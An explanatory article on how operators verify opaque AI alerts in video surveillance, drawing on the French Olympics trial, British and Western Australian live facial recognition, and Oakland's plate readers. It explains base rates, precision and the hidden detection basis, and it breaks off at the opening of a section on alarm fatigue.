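# Human verification of opaque AI alerts in video surveillance

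## What happens between an AI alert and a human decision?

Video analytics software scans surveillance video for things its users have configured it to find, such as a person on a railway track, an unattended bag or a wanted person's face. When it finds a possible match, it sends an alert to an operator, who may be in a control room, a shop or a police van. The operator's first task is verification, which means checking whether the alert is correct before anyone acts on it. Operators often have to do this without the detection basis, meaning whatever led the software to send the alert (the object or face in the image, the score, the rule). An alert with some or all of its detection basis hidden is called an opaque alert.

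Alerts come in two sorts, which lead to rather different checks. An event alert concerns a situation or an object, such as a person entering a closed tunnel or a suitcase left on a platform. An identity alert signals that a face on camera resembles one on a watchlist, the set of face images that live facial recognition compares with the faces of people passing a camera. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) gives the example of an offender whose football banning order forbids travel to matches abroad. Police put his custody photograph on the watchlist at St Pancras International station before kick-off, and an alert there would suggest that he is breaking the order.

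### Why use software at all

The usual argument for software is that operators have more cameras than they can watch. The French national railway company SNCF had about 70,000 cameras, 20,000 in stations and 50,000 on trains, and a few dozen video operators, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of a French trial of video analytics around the Paris Olympics. That is roughly a thousand cameras or more per operator, even if all the operators were on shift at once. Other control rooms have fewer cameras per operator, but still more than anyone can watch. *See no evil*, a review of the cognitive demands of surveillance work by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, cites rooms where staff monitored up to 50 screens and single operators were responsible for up to 175 cameras.

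Operators cannot watch everything, and Hodgetts and colleagues describe them choosing what to watch by rules of thumb, recent experience and personal bias. An operator may sensibly keep returning to a car park after a run of thefts, but may also follow a youth in a hooded sweatshirt for a long time and miss something more serious on another screen.

People miss a lot even when they have only one video to watch. In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015) had 42 full-time surveillance operators watch a 90-minute video and look for four types of target behaviour. They then collected data from 31 novices and divided the professionals into generalists and specialists, according to the surveillance they did at work. The 73 participants detected half of the target behaviours overall and raised many false alarms. Because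 that figure includes the novices, it is not the detection rate for professionals alone.

As a group, the 42 professionals did not get worse over time. In most vigilance research, performance falls after 20 to 35 minutes, according to Donald's thesis *Optimal characteristics of inserted graphic objects in stimulating CCTV operator vigilance*, which also uses a 90-minute surveillance video. Among the 42, novices and generalists got worse, while specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved. *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the footage came from asset protection in heavy industry and that participants differed a lot in how they managed their attention. The right kind of experience therefore seems to help people stay alert, though the overall detection rate was still poor.

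That experiment tested unaided search, so it supports using software to direct operators' attention but does not measure how well they judge the alerts they then receive. Buying the software also does not mean that every camera is covered. In the French trial, SNCF analysed at most about 300 video streams at a time, out of 11,000 fixed cameras in Paris-region stations. Analysing more streams would have required more servers, more licences and the individual setup of more cameras.

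The software doesn't remove the need for a person. Hodgetts and colleagues point out that these systems miss things and raise false alarms, and that even when one correctly detects a change, somebody has to judge how much the change matters. For example, looking around is ordinary in a shopping centre but may seem odd in an airport security queue.

### An event alert, from camera to record

A fixed camera films a suitcase on a station platform and sends the video to a server, where the detector runs. In some systems, the detector runs inside the camera instead. The supplier has trained the detector's algorithms on many short clips, each labelled to show whether it contains the event to be detected. In the systems France tried, training ended before delivery, and the software did not keep learning from the stations' cameras.

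Staff then have to calibrate each camera in the supplier's interface by drawing zones on the picture, choosing which events to detect in them and setting thresholds. A threshold is the score above which the software sends an alert. The score usually measures how well the image fits what the detector has learned to recognise, although for crowd density it can simply be the number of people per square metre. The suitcase alert also depends on a rule, for example that nobody has been beside the suitcase for a minute. The zones are also why SNCF used only cameras without optical zoom. When an operator turns or zooms a camera, the zone can drop out of view, or move with the picture and cover floor that nobody meant to monitor.

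When the conditions are met, the software stamps the video stream with the time and the event, and the stamp triggers the alert. The committee's sample stamp reads, in translation, "camera C100, 31 July 2024, 12:15, crowd movement". SNCF's operators likewise received the camera, date, time and type of event. Because a busy scene can meet the same conditions repeatedly, the supplier gave RATP, the Paris transport operator, a minimum gap between successive alerts from the same camera, zone and event type. RATP cut the gap to 30 seconds because a longer one could have prevented an alert for a second, more important event.

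After an alert, an operator has to check the video. At SNCF, the operator opened the ordinary video system, found the camera and worked out unaided what the alert was about, using neighbouring cameras if they helped. At RATP, alert operators in a separate room made a first check, using adjacent cameras for another angle and working in pairs when in doubt. If an event seemed real or possible, they told the security control room the event type and the camera, and the control room decided whether to send anyone.

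At RATP, one group of people could dismiss an alert and another decided whether to send a team, and the control room did not receive every alert directly. According to the committee, this was because direct alerts would have required extra screens in the control room, which were difficult to fit in for a trial. But if the first group wrongly dismissed an alert, the people who could send a team might never hear of it.

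The last step is to record how the alert was handled. SNCF logged which user had processed and acknowledged each alert. In Cannes, municipal police officers signed in with individual passwords so that an electronic register could trace how each of them handled alerts. But official reports can omit the software. In one SNCF case, an alert indicated a person in a tunnel closed to the public. The operator saw the trespasser live on that camera and called the railway's security team. The offence report names the operator but does not mention the algorithm. The committee says the algorithm was left out because a human made the detection. A human did make the final judgement, but a reader of the report could not tell that the operator had checked that camera because of an alert.

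### An identity alert

Live facial recognition follows the same steps but makes a different comparison. A person walks through the zone of recognition, the part of the camera's view where faces are clear enough to compare. The software turns the face into a biometric template, a mathematical representation of its features, and compares it with the templates of people on the watchlist. British Transport Police describe watchlists of several hundred to a few thousand entries. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above the threshold triggers an alert that shows the officer the face from the camera and the image from the watchlist.

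The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the shared vocabulary for police forces in England and Wales, calls the officer's check "adjudication" and defines it as a human assessment of the alert to decide whether to engage with the person. The officer should consider, for instance, whether the person was looking down or eating, whether glare or rain affected the picture, and how the algorithm performs. A public guide from the UK government (2025) describes the check more simply, as the officer comparing the two images and deciding whether they match.

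If the officer then stops the person, their conversation is a further check. British Transport Police rule out any action based on the alert alone, and their officers record the decision in the facial recognition software. The College gives the decision to the engagement officer, with help from the system's operator. The British Transport Police policy differs slightly, as it lets either of them decide.

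More of the basis for this alert is visible than for the suitcase alert at SNCF, because the officer can compare the two faces. But the officer probably has less time, since the person is walking away. A mistake also harms a particular person, the stranger whom the police stop in the street.

British police now regularly use live facial recognition. The UK government lists thirteen forces that had used it or were using it as of November 2025. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) gives the Metropolitan Police's own figure of around 2,500 arrests of wanted people since the start of 2024, which excludes alerts that led to no arrest. Computer Weekly reports that the force plans to install static cameras on lampposts and other street furniture across London's West End and Soho by the end of 2026, with officers monitoring them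 remotely. Until now the cameras have been on specialist vans.

### Right and wrong alerts, right and wrong silences

An alert can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one. For an abandoned bag there are four possible outcomes:

| | The software sends an alert | The software sends no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has abandoned a bag | Correct alert | Missed event |
| Nobody has abandoned a bag | False alert | Correct silence |

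False alerts take up operators' time, and the French committee notes that too many of them make operators lose confidence in the system. Missed events are harder to count because nothing appears on the operator's screen, so a missed bag stays unknown unless somebody happens to notice it. To measure misses properly, people have to watch the same footage as the software, or stage events and check whether it detects them. The committee asked several times for checks on a sample of footage, and it would have liked staff to leave objects behind or walk into forbidden zones on purpose, but the organisations in the trial did little of this. Facial recognition is easier to test this way. Police can put their own staff on what the College calls a Blue Watchlist, send them through the crowd and count how many trigger an alert.

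Deciding which alerts are correct is harder than it looks from the table. If the suitcase stands alone in the picture for a minute while its owner waits just out of shot, nobody has abandoned it, so the alert is false by the definition above. But the software has applied its rule correctly, and the committee accepts that the alert could count as a successful detection, since an operator would want to check. The committee separates technical errors, where the software misreads the scene, from operational ones, where the alert fits the settings but doesn't interest the operator (a maintenance worker in a closed area, for example). SNCF had to decide for itself which objects were relevant. It treated a suitcase or an opaque bin bag as potentially relevant because nobody could see inside, but not a broom or a cleaning bucket. Two sites with identical software could report quite different results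 just by sorting their alerts differently.

The scoring of face alerts depends partly on the operator, whose own work one might want to test. In the College's scheme, an alert counts as false when the operator decides that the two images show different people, without anyone speaking to the person concerned. If the operator wrongly dismisses a genuine match, the record will show a false alert by the software. Only the "confirmed" categories, for cases where an officer has engaged with the person, include a further check.

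Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. If the software sends ten alerts about abandoned bags and three of the bags are abandoned, precision is 30%. The alert threshold affects this figure. Lowering it catches more of the abandoned bags but usually brings more false alerts, and raising it does the reverse. The College advises setting the threshold to maximise the chance of true alerts while keeping false ones to an acceptable level, so someone has to decide what level is acceptable.

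The base rate is how often the event the software is looking for occurs among everything it examines, such as the proportion of bags passing through a station in a day that somebody has really abandoned. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, but this may not be clear from the figures that police and suppliers quote. The College's false alert rate, for instance, is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who pass the camera, so one false alert per 1,000 passers-by is a rate of 0.1%. Its true recognition rate is 90% if the software sends alerts for nine of the ten people on the watchlist who walk past. Calculating precision from these two rates also requires knowing how many of the passers-by were on the watchlist. When very few of them were, an accurate system can still send mostly false alerts.

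## What is hidden from the person who checks the alert, and why?

When most alerts are false, much of an operator's job is finding out what triggered each one. Suppose an abandoned-object alert from a crowded station platform shows a still picture with a box around a dark shape beside a bench. The shape might be an unattended suitcase, a suitcase whose owner is sitting behind it in a coat the same colour as the wall, or a puddle. The operator can probably tell which within seconds and, if the alert is false, can see roughly what went wrong.

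If the alert consists only of a camera number, the operator opens the camera and sees sixty people, a few dozen bags and a cleaning trolley, without knowing whether to look for a bag, a trespasser or a crush. SNCF's alerts also gave the time and the type of event, which would narrow the search to objects but not remove the need for it. A train may have come in the meantime, and the owner may have left with the suitcase. An operator who finds nothing can't tell whether the bag has gone or never existed. The operator might also find an unrelated bag with no owner nearby and record the alert as correct, even though a puddle triggered it.

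Puddles and inconspicuous owners caused errors in the French trial. The Comité d'évaluation also lists benches, cleaning equipment and shadows as causes. More seriously, it reports that the software classed people sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects.

### What can be missing

The box in the example shows the place and the object. For an intrusion alert, the operator may also need to see the detection zone. A camera flattens the scene, so the head and torso of someone standing on a platform can appear to be over the track. The software may wrongly report that person as being on it. If the zone is drawn on the picture, the operator can see the overlap. Without it, the operator sees people waiting for a train and can't tell whether the software misjudged the perspective or somebody was on the track and has climbed back.

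The rule behind an alert is more detailed than the name of the event. In the French trial, the software could not tell one person from another, so if a bag's owner walked off and a stranger stopped beside it, the software could treat the bag as attended and send no alert. According to the committee, the software usually detected luggage correctly when the surrounding area was empty, which is uncommon in a station. An operator who doesn't know the rule has no reason to trust the software less on a crowded platform than on an empty one.

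Without the score, a borderline alert looks the same as a clear one, so an operator with five alerts waiting can't start with the strongest. Not knowing the threshold also makes it hard to interpret the absence of an alert. Organisations in the trial often set a high threshold for crowd density, for example more than ten people at over five per square metre. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. Some of these settings were meant to spare operators false alerts. But an operator who doesn't know the density threshold can't tell from the lack of an alert whether a platform is comfortable or has four people on every square metre.

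Anyone who knew about the training data and the settings could have predicted some of the mistakes. Training footage often lacks the furniture and equipment of a particular station. Staff calibrated cameras in fine weather before the Olympics, and heavy rain at the start of the Games affected detection so much that they had to switch some cameras off temporarily. An operator who knew this would suspect puddles on a wet day, while others would have to work it out from a run of false alerts. Even then they could do little, because SNCF did not let its operators change the settings, and the software had no button for pausing analysis on a camera where, for example, cleaners kept triggering alerts.

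The model's internal workings are the numerical weights that turn an image into a score. An engineer needs them to investigate why the model gave a puddle a score similar to a suitcase's. The weights are probably the least important thing hidden from an operator checking a single alert, because the operator can look at the platform without them and seeing them would not help.

With identity alerts, the reason a person is on the watchlist may also be hidden. In the St Pancras example, the officer could not learn about the football banning order from two matching faces. The reason also affects how the officer should act, since a missing teenager calls for a quite different approach from someone wanted for a stabbing. An officer shown only the two faces could check the identity but could not judge whether a stop was justified or notice that the entry was out of date.

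### The French finding on missing reasons

In a short passage headed "L'absence de visualisation des motifs de signalisation" (roughly "No display of the reasons for alerts"), the committee reports that software from both Wintics (used by SNCF, RATP and the Paris police) and Videtics (used by Cannes) gave operators the type of event but did not mark it on the image. The marking was available only during calibration, to the people setting up the cameras. The committee thought that showing it to operators could have made detection simpler or helped them understand why the software had sent an unjustified alert.

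RATP would have been interested in this, but SNCF had not asked for it because it preferred its operators to analyse the image without being influenced by the software. The municipal police in Cannes took a similar view and stressed that officers should watch actively, because the force thought this would make human control effective.

At SNCF, the software had already produced the information needed to outline what triggered an alert. The video it analysed contained the outlines of objects and people as well as the detection zones. The software used these to check whether the conditions for an alert were met, then deleted them immediately, so the operator never saw them. The committee suggests in a footnote that the software could have circled the part of the image showing that someone had entered a forbidden zone.

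SNCF's concern is reasonable, since a box draws the eye and suggests an answer. But the alert has already influenced the operator by giving the words "abandoned object" and a camera name. Removing the box doesn't undo that, and it leaves the operator with less to check the alert against. The committee reports what each organisation preferred but gives no comparison of operators working with and without the box, so its finding does not establish which side was right.

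### How detectors reach an alert

At SNCF there was an outline to show. Some detectors have much less to offer, and this depends on how they reach an alert.

A rule-based detector is the easiest to explain. To detect an intrusion, the software finds the people in the picture, compares their positions with a restricted zone and sends an alert if anyone is inside. The reason for an alert is the rule and the values that satisfied it, such as a crowd density of six people per square metre against a limit of five. *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), which concerns streams of numbers rather than video, points out that a simple threshold is easy to explain and to draw on a chart. In video, though, the rule usually relies on a trained model to find the people. If that model mistakes a shadow for a person, the software can show that it counted a "person" inside the zone, but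 not why the model made the mistake.

An object detector learns from labelled examples. For each image, it typically produces a box, a label and a score, and it sends an alert when the score for a label such as "firearm" passes a threshold. The alert can show only that the thing in the box received a high score as a firearm. In the first test in Cannes, outstretched arms and people scratching their noses triggered gun alerts. A box around the arm would have let an officer dismiss the alert at a glance, but it would not have explained why the arm received a high score as a gun.

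An anomaly detector has no list of objects or events to find. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) describes the dominant method. Each training video has a single label, which shows whether anything abnormal happens in it but not what or when. The software divides the video into snippets, and an encoder, a network already trained on other data, turns each snippet into a long list of numbers called features. The detector reduces each list to one anomaly score. Training raises the scores of the most abnormal-looking snippets in the abnormal videos and lowers the scores of snippets from normal videos.

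After training, a fight and a burglary might both score 0.9, and the person checking the alert couldn't tell them apart from the score. The alert means roughly that the features resemble those of videos that people labelled abnormal. The labels didn't specify what made those videos abnormal, so the detector may have learned to respond to something irrelevant. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev cite work by Liu and Ma showing that these detectors use the background of a scene as a cue instead of the event. If many of the crimes in the training videos took place in dim car parks, for instance, a dim car park might raise the score even when nothing is happening there.

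An anomaly detector may be unable to give a reason for its alert because it may never have produced anything equivalent to a sentence such as "two men are fighting". According to *Instance-Aligned Captions for Explainable Video Anomaly Detection* (2026), systems that output only a score can notify a user that something abnormal has happened, but not who started it or which objects or areas it affected.

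Some anomaly detectors are easier to explain than others. *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* gives the example of software that compares each new stretch of data with earlier ones, so it can show the closest match and how much the two differ. A video system built on the same principle could perhaps show the operator the most similar ordinary scene for comparison, even if it didn't name the event.

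Developers have also tried adding explanations to detectors that lack them, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the score. According to D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, these maps show which regions matter to a model but not what it relies on there, and most video anomaly detectors work on encoder features anyway, rather than raw pixels.

Written captions look more helpful, but the software may generate them separately from the score. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev tested Holmes-VAU, a system that produces both, on a robbery video from the system's own developers. When they changed the prompt to tell the system to ignore a particular person, the explanation changed but still mentioned that person, and the anomaly score stayed almost the same. They used a single video, so the test doesn't show how often this happens. They also name an exception, a system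 called VERA, which uses learned questions in producing its score. An operator could still use a separately generated caption as a description of the scene, but should not take it as the reason for the alert.

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev's method, ETU, tests what a score depends on by changing the detector's input. It first builds a graph of the people or other agents in the video, their actions and the outcomes. It then rebuilds the video's features twice, once from the whole graph and once with part of the graph masked, and gives both versions to the detector. If masking the outcomes cuts the score from 0.9 to 0.4, the score depended heavily on content connected with them. They tested six detectors on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance footage. In all six, removing the chains that led to outcomes changed the score far more than removing the same number of items at random.

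That is encouraging, but the difference disappeared without a training objective that makes the graph model sensitive to those chains. The method also doesn't measure how much a detector relies on the background, one of the main worries about these detectors. It could help someone audit a detector before buying it, but it would not give an operator a reason for the alert on the screen.

### Why the reason stays hidden

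Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) attributes opacity to deliberate secrecy by companies or states, most people's lack of technical training, and the mismatch between how machine learning works and how people reason. The anomaly detector is a clear example of the mismatch. The argument for accepting this kind of opacity is that abnormal events are rare and hard to predict, so nobody can write a rule for each one in advance. The French trial avoided much of this problem by limiting the software to eight listed events, such as intrusions, abandoned objects and fires, and by excluding behavioural analysis. Most of what its operators could not see was hidden for reasons other than the mismatch.

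Lack of training is partly an organisational choice. RATP gave each operator about an hour on the Wintics software, and the Paris police gave theirs two. The committee calls the technical training fairly brief and the software easy to learn. But operators can learn to open and close alerts in an hour without learning why wet floors cause false ones. The interior ministry ran the contract and supervised calibration. RATP found the trial too centralised and wanted direct access to Wintics to run simulations.

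Secrecy can keep even elected representatives from finding out how a system works. Aulnay-sous-Bois, a town near Paris, used algorithmic video surveillance between 2021 and 2023. The opposition councillor Oussouf Siby asked for a copy of the contract to learn the software's specifications, and the town refused, according to an AFP report that Boursorama published in 2026. The report gives no reason for the refusal, so the town may not have been protecting the supplier's trade secrets.

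Suppliers have a decent case for trade secrecy, since publishing a model and its training data would make them easy to copy. A buyer can still obtain information in confidence, and the French law behind the Olympic trial required outside suppliers to provide full technical documentation. Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason for not showing an operator an outline around the detected object, such as a suitcase, because a competitor would learn very little from it.

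Data minimisation probably explains more of what was missing in France. Under the EU's data protection regulation, organisations may process only the personal data they need for their purpose. The French law went further and allowed the software to indicate only the listed event. The committee concluded that the trial respected data minimisation. It noted that the algorithms did not keep data about the things they detected in the images or pass it on to users. The servers kept only the alert details and the settings.

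Data minimisation is a strong argument against storing the outlines. The software outlines people all day, most of whom never trigger an alert, and a stored record would reveal a lot about their movements. It is less clear why minimisation should prevent an operator from seeing one outline for a few seconds, when the ordinary video already shows the same person. A strict reading of the law might rule out even that, although the committee discusses the outline as a missing function rather than a prohibited one. If everything is deleted, a later reviewer can't establish whether an alert concerned the suitcase or the puddle.

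Security is another reason to restrict what operators can see. SNCF gave its operators no access to the Wintics software, which the committee says limited the cybersecurity risks. SNCF also argued that letting only administrators change the settings prevented misuse, because an operator could not redirect the software towards an area or purpose that the law did not allow. These are reasons to withhold controls from operators, but they are weak reasons to withhold a read-only picture showing the zone and the object.

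Finally, the alert software and the ordinary video system may be separate. In Cannes, Videtics supplied a dedicated server, which received video from only the 17 cameras in the trial, out of the town's 997. The town did not let the server communicate with the outside, even with Videtics, so the company's staff had to come in person to maintain it. The town also did not connect the alert software to the software that ran its video centre. Officers checked alerts at a dedicated computer in a separate room.

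This arrangement protected the video and made it easier to control who saw the alerts. But the two systems weren't linked, so an alert could not automatically open the nearby cameras in the video centre's software, which might have shown a bag's owner standing just out of shot. The Paris police also separated the video streams, on the instructions of the national cybersecurity agency, but their operators worked at dedicated consoles inside existing command rooms that required clearance to enter. Protecting the data therefore didn't require a separate room, but Cannes used one because it had to restrict access to municipal police officers.

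## Why are so many alerts false when the detector is accurate?

A detector can classify nearly everything correctly and still send mostly false alerts, because the events it looks for are rare. Suppose the software examines 1,000,000 short video clips a day, ten of which contain the event. Suppose also that it catches 95% of events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other clips. On an average day, it sends 9.5 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so under 1% of its alerts are correct.

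### The arithmetic of rare events

Precision depends on the base rate (b), the detection rate (d) and the false-alert rate (f), which here means the share of clips without the event that trigger an alert. Among N clips, N × b contain the event and the software catches N × b × d of them. The other N × (1 − b) clips produce N × (1 − b) × f false alerts. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts cancels N and gives:

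precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose 0.001% of clips contain the event (b), and the detector flags 95% of those clips (d) and 0.1% of the rest (f). Precision is then 0.94%, so most alerts are false. An alert still raises the probability that a clip contains the event almost a thousandfold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 106.

This detector classifies 99.9% of clips correctly, but a detector that never sent an alert would classify 99.999% correctly. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a claim about overall accuracy.

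Catching every event would raise precision, the share of alerts that are correct, to only about 1%. Cutting false alerts to 0.01% of clips would raise it to about 9%. For half the alerts to be correct, the software could raise a false alert on only about one clip in 105,000.

If each check takes 30 seconds, checking 1,010 alerts a day takes about 8.4 hours, or 53 minutes for every real event found. At a misfire rate of 0.01%, the total checking time falls to 55 minutes a day. Spending 53 minutes to find one person on a railway track might be worthwhile, but probably not to find one forgotten suitcase.

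A control room that is open all day could handle 8.4 hours of checking if the alerts arrived evenly, but they often arrive in bursts because one cause, such as heavy rain, can trigger many at once. At the Cannes film festival, with one officer on each shift, the software sent 37,194 alerts and officers dealt with only 25,639, none of which required anyone to go to the scene, according to the Comité d'évaluation. A long run of false alerts can also affect how operators treat the next one.

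Computer security has the same problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) estimates that, with typical false-alarm rates and 2011 data volumes, an organisation would need more than 37,000 analysts on each shift. That calculation treats every packet of network data separately, and the problem shrinks when analysts group packets into sessions. False-alarm rates had fallen only about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while data volumes had grown by much more. Something similar can happen in video surveillance, because doubling the number of similar cameras doubles the false alerts even if precision stays the same.

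### What a stricter threshold costs

A better detector could reduce false alerts without missing more events. Raising the threshold on the same detector also reduces false alerts, but it usually means missing more real events, because some of them have low scores. The invented figures below illustrate this trade-off, again assuming ten events in a million clips and 30 seconds per check.

| Threshold | Events caught | Misfires | Alerts a day | Precision | Checking time a day | Events missed a day |
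|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 0.1% | 1,010 | 0.9% | 8.4 hours | 0.5 |
| Medium | 80% | 0.01% | 108 | 7% | 54 minutes | 2 |
| High | 50% | 0.001% | 15 | 33% | 7.5 minutes | 5 |

At the high threshold, the software misses half of the events. This threshold still looks best to anyone who sees only the alerts, because operators have few to check and a third of them are real.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a similar trade-off for systems that flag a person when enough attributes match. Requiring more matches cuts false flags sharply at first. Beyond a certain point, the system also misses real targets, and precision improves more slowly or levels off. Precision approaches 100% only when the system flags almost no one.

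Cannes raised its alert threshold after the festival to reduce the officers' workload, and both managers and officers called the drop in false alerts decisive. Without a count of missed events, nobody can tell how many more the system missed as a result.

### Two error rates from one trial

Alerts about rare targets don't have to be mostly false. From June to October 2026, the Western Australian Police Force tried live facial recognition at 43 locations. Its own page on the trial, *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, reports 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts. It puts the error rate at 0.00065% and says this reflects "a high level of system accuracy".

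That percentage is the nine incorrect alerts divided by all the faces scanned. The French technology site KultureGeek points out that those nine were also about 3% of the 292 alerts. The first figure is roughly a passer-by's chance of triggering a false alert. The second is the chance that an alert shown to an officer is wrong, which is what the officer needs to know when deciding whether to stop someone.

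British police forces have published similar figures. Essex Police had one wrong alert in 383,356 match attempts, but one in 61 alerts, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. BBC News's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Metropolitan Police gave a false alert rate of 0.0003% for more than three million faces.

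A 3% error rate among alerts is very good. The trial's 283 correct alerts were about one for every 4,900 faces. With the 0.1% false-alert rate per face from the earlier example, the trial would also have produced around 1,400 false alerts, and its precision would have been about 17%. It did better because its false-alert rate per face was about 150 times lower.

Precision can still vary from place to place. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, about a third of the alert rate for the whole trial. If the false-alert rate per face was the same as in the whole trial, one or two of those 15 alerts (about 10%) were probably wrong. The police don't give the actual number of false alerts.

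According to KultureGeek, officers approached and questioned all nine people wrongly flagged, and the police commissioner said none of them was arrested. So either officers screened out none of the false alerts when they compared the images, or the police counted an alert as incorrect only if officers approached the person flagged.

### Accuracy on another camera

All these calculations depend on a false-alert rate, and a supplier's figure may come from very different footage. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested simple anomaly detectors that learn what normal footage looks like and give a high score to anything unlike it. The study measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. AUC averaged 0.704 when the training and test footage came from the same dataset and 0.499, about the 0.5 expected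 from chance, when they came from different datasets.

When Rashidi set the threshold to catch 90% of abnormal frames, the median was 31,931 false alarms an hour. Operators would face far fewer separate incidents, because he assumed ten frames a second and counted each wrongly flagged frame as an alarm, so ten seconds of one misjudged scene would count as 100. He also deliberately kept the detectors simple, and a commercial product set up for each camera might do much better. The detectors' drop to chance-level performance on unfamiliar footage is more worrying, because it doesn't depend on how he counted alarms.

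The base rates in these datasets are also unrealistically high for most cameras. Depending on the dataset, between 5.9% and 82% of the test frames were abnormal. On the dataset with 82%, software that flagged every frame would have a precision of 82%.

### One car, many alerts

Rashidi's frames are an extreme case of a common problem, in which one event produces many alerts. Automated licence-plate readers photograph passing vehicles and compare their plates with lists of wanted ones. A stolen car that passes twelve cameras can trigger twelve alerts, all of them correct.

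Oakland, California, has such a system from the company Flock Safety. The police department's annual report, included in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026), lists 290 cameras (some news reports say 293), 638,747,333 plate readings and 1,099,837 alerts in 2025. That is about 3,000 alerts a day, or two a minute. Spending 30 seconds checking each alert would take about 25 hours of work a day.

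Stolen plates accounted for 620,331 of the alerts and stolen vehicles for 33,235. The police left both types switched off because they had too few staff to respond, so officers presumably never received most of these alerts. The department wanted to receive them only at quieter times, but Flock had not yet provided that option. Alerts for vehicles linked to felonies stayed on. There seem to have been 3,779 of these in 2025, about ten a day, although the report appears to swap the figures for 2024 and 2025.

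The police report does not describe the million alerts as false, although Origo, a Hungarian news site, did. Origo also said they were seventy times the number of thefts, but this comparison seems to mix up two periods. According to Carscoops (2026), Flock's chief strategy officer, Rahul Sidhu, had said on social media that any department with limited resources would struggle with the volume of alerts. A critic, Bryan Culbertson, responded that only about 3,000 cars had been stolen and that Flock had sent 70 times as many alerts. His numbers fit the roughly 210,000 stolen-plate and stolen-vehicle alerts from July to December 2024, not the total for 2025.

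*Flock Found More Stolen Cars Than Oakland Could Chase*, an opinion piece by Tan that is favourable to Flock, argues that the cameras worked and the city couldn't keep up. Tan may be right about the staffing, but the same car can trigger several alerts, which weakens his argument as well as Culbertson's. The police report doesn't give the number of different vehicles or the number of wrong alerts, so readers can't work out from it how useful the alerts were.

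A correctly read plate can also lead to a wrong stop if the list is out of date. The Los Angeles police inspector general found that plate readings led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles but also to 161 stops of vehicles that turned out not to be stolen, according to CBS News' *LAPD pauses use of Flock license plate reading cameras*. The inspector general blamed inaccurate or outdated police databases. Oakland's policy requires officers to verify every alert through the state's law enforcement telecommunications system, according to Flock Safety's *Oakland CA PD* (2025) page. This should catch an outdated copy of the list, but perhaps not a mistake in the original record.

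### Correct alerts that nobody needs

Some false alerts are technical, meaning the software made a mistake. Others are operational, meaning the software was right but the operator had no use for the alert. The French committee's figures for the Olympic Games show how much technical precision and usefulness can differ.

| Type of alert | Alerts | Technically correct | Operationally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
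| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 102 (38%) | 21 (8%) |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 (1%) |
| RATP, intrusions | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 (0.7%) |
| RATP, crowd density | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 (0.3%) |

At SNCF, station furniture caused 94 of the 168 technical errors, and reflections, puddles and lighting caused another 35. Of the 102 technically correct alerts, 81 were about cleaning equipment. Better training data might help the software recognise a bench, but alerts about a cleaner's bucket could still waste the operator's time even if the software identified the bucket correctly.

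RATP's density alerts were the most accurate in the table but the least useful. A supplier could fairly advertise 88% precision for them, while an operator would have checked 346 alerts to find one that mattered. SNCF and RATP had their own criteria for relevance, but in every one of the four rows, most alerts had no operational use.

### Why missed events are seldom measured

Finding missed events by searching the footage that produced no alerts takes far too long. In the original example, the software misses one event every two days. Someone randomly checking clips that produced no alerts would have to look at about two million, on average, to find one missed event. At 30 seconds each, that would take nearly 17,000 hours.

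Organisations in the French trial cited a lack of time and resources. The committee accepted this for crowd movements, which are hard to stage, but less readily for other events. SNCF tried a less demanding method, comparing its control room's incident reports with the alerts, and found no incident of the relevant types on the cameras and dates in the trial. This method can reveal only misses that somebody else reported. It also depends on where the cameras are. When SNCF looked into crowding at Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, it found that none of the cameras set up to measure density could have detected it.

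At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic venue outside Paris, the software detected two police patrols that had entered a detection zone. The Paris police checked whether it had missed any others only after the committee asked them to, and found that no other patrols had entered. The check was useful and apparently easy, but two patrols are too few to show much about how often the software misses one.

Staged tests also need to be fairly large. A detector that catches only 86% of abandoned bags has about a 5% chance of catching 20 staged ones in a row. Staged events may also be easier to detect than real ones, for instance if staff leave the bag in plain view on an empty platform.

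The Western Australian police also don't say how many people on their watchlist walked past a camera. The list held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. If the 283 correct alerts came from 300 passes by people on the list, the system caught 94% of them, but if there were 600 passes, it caught only 47%. The published error rate would be the same in both cases.

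## How do operators respond to alerts that are often wrong, or almost always right?

Operators tend to ignore alerts that are usually wrong and to accept, without much checking, alerts that are usually right. Alarm fatigue means slower, weaker or absent responses after many false or useless alerts. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough independent checking. The same operator can show both. At a station where most bag alerts concern cleaning equipment, for example, an operator might close them unread, then trust a face alert because the last thirty were correct. In experiments, both became more common when people had more other tasks.

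### Alerts that are usually false

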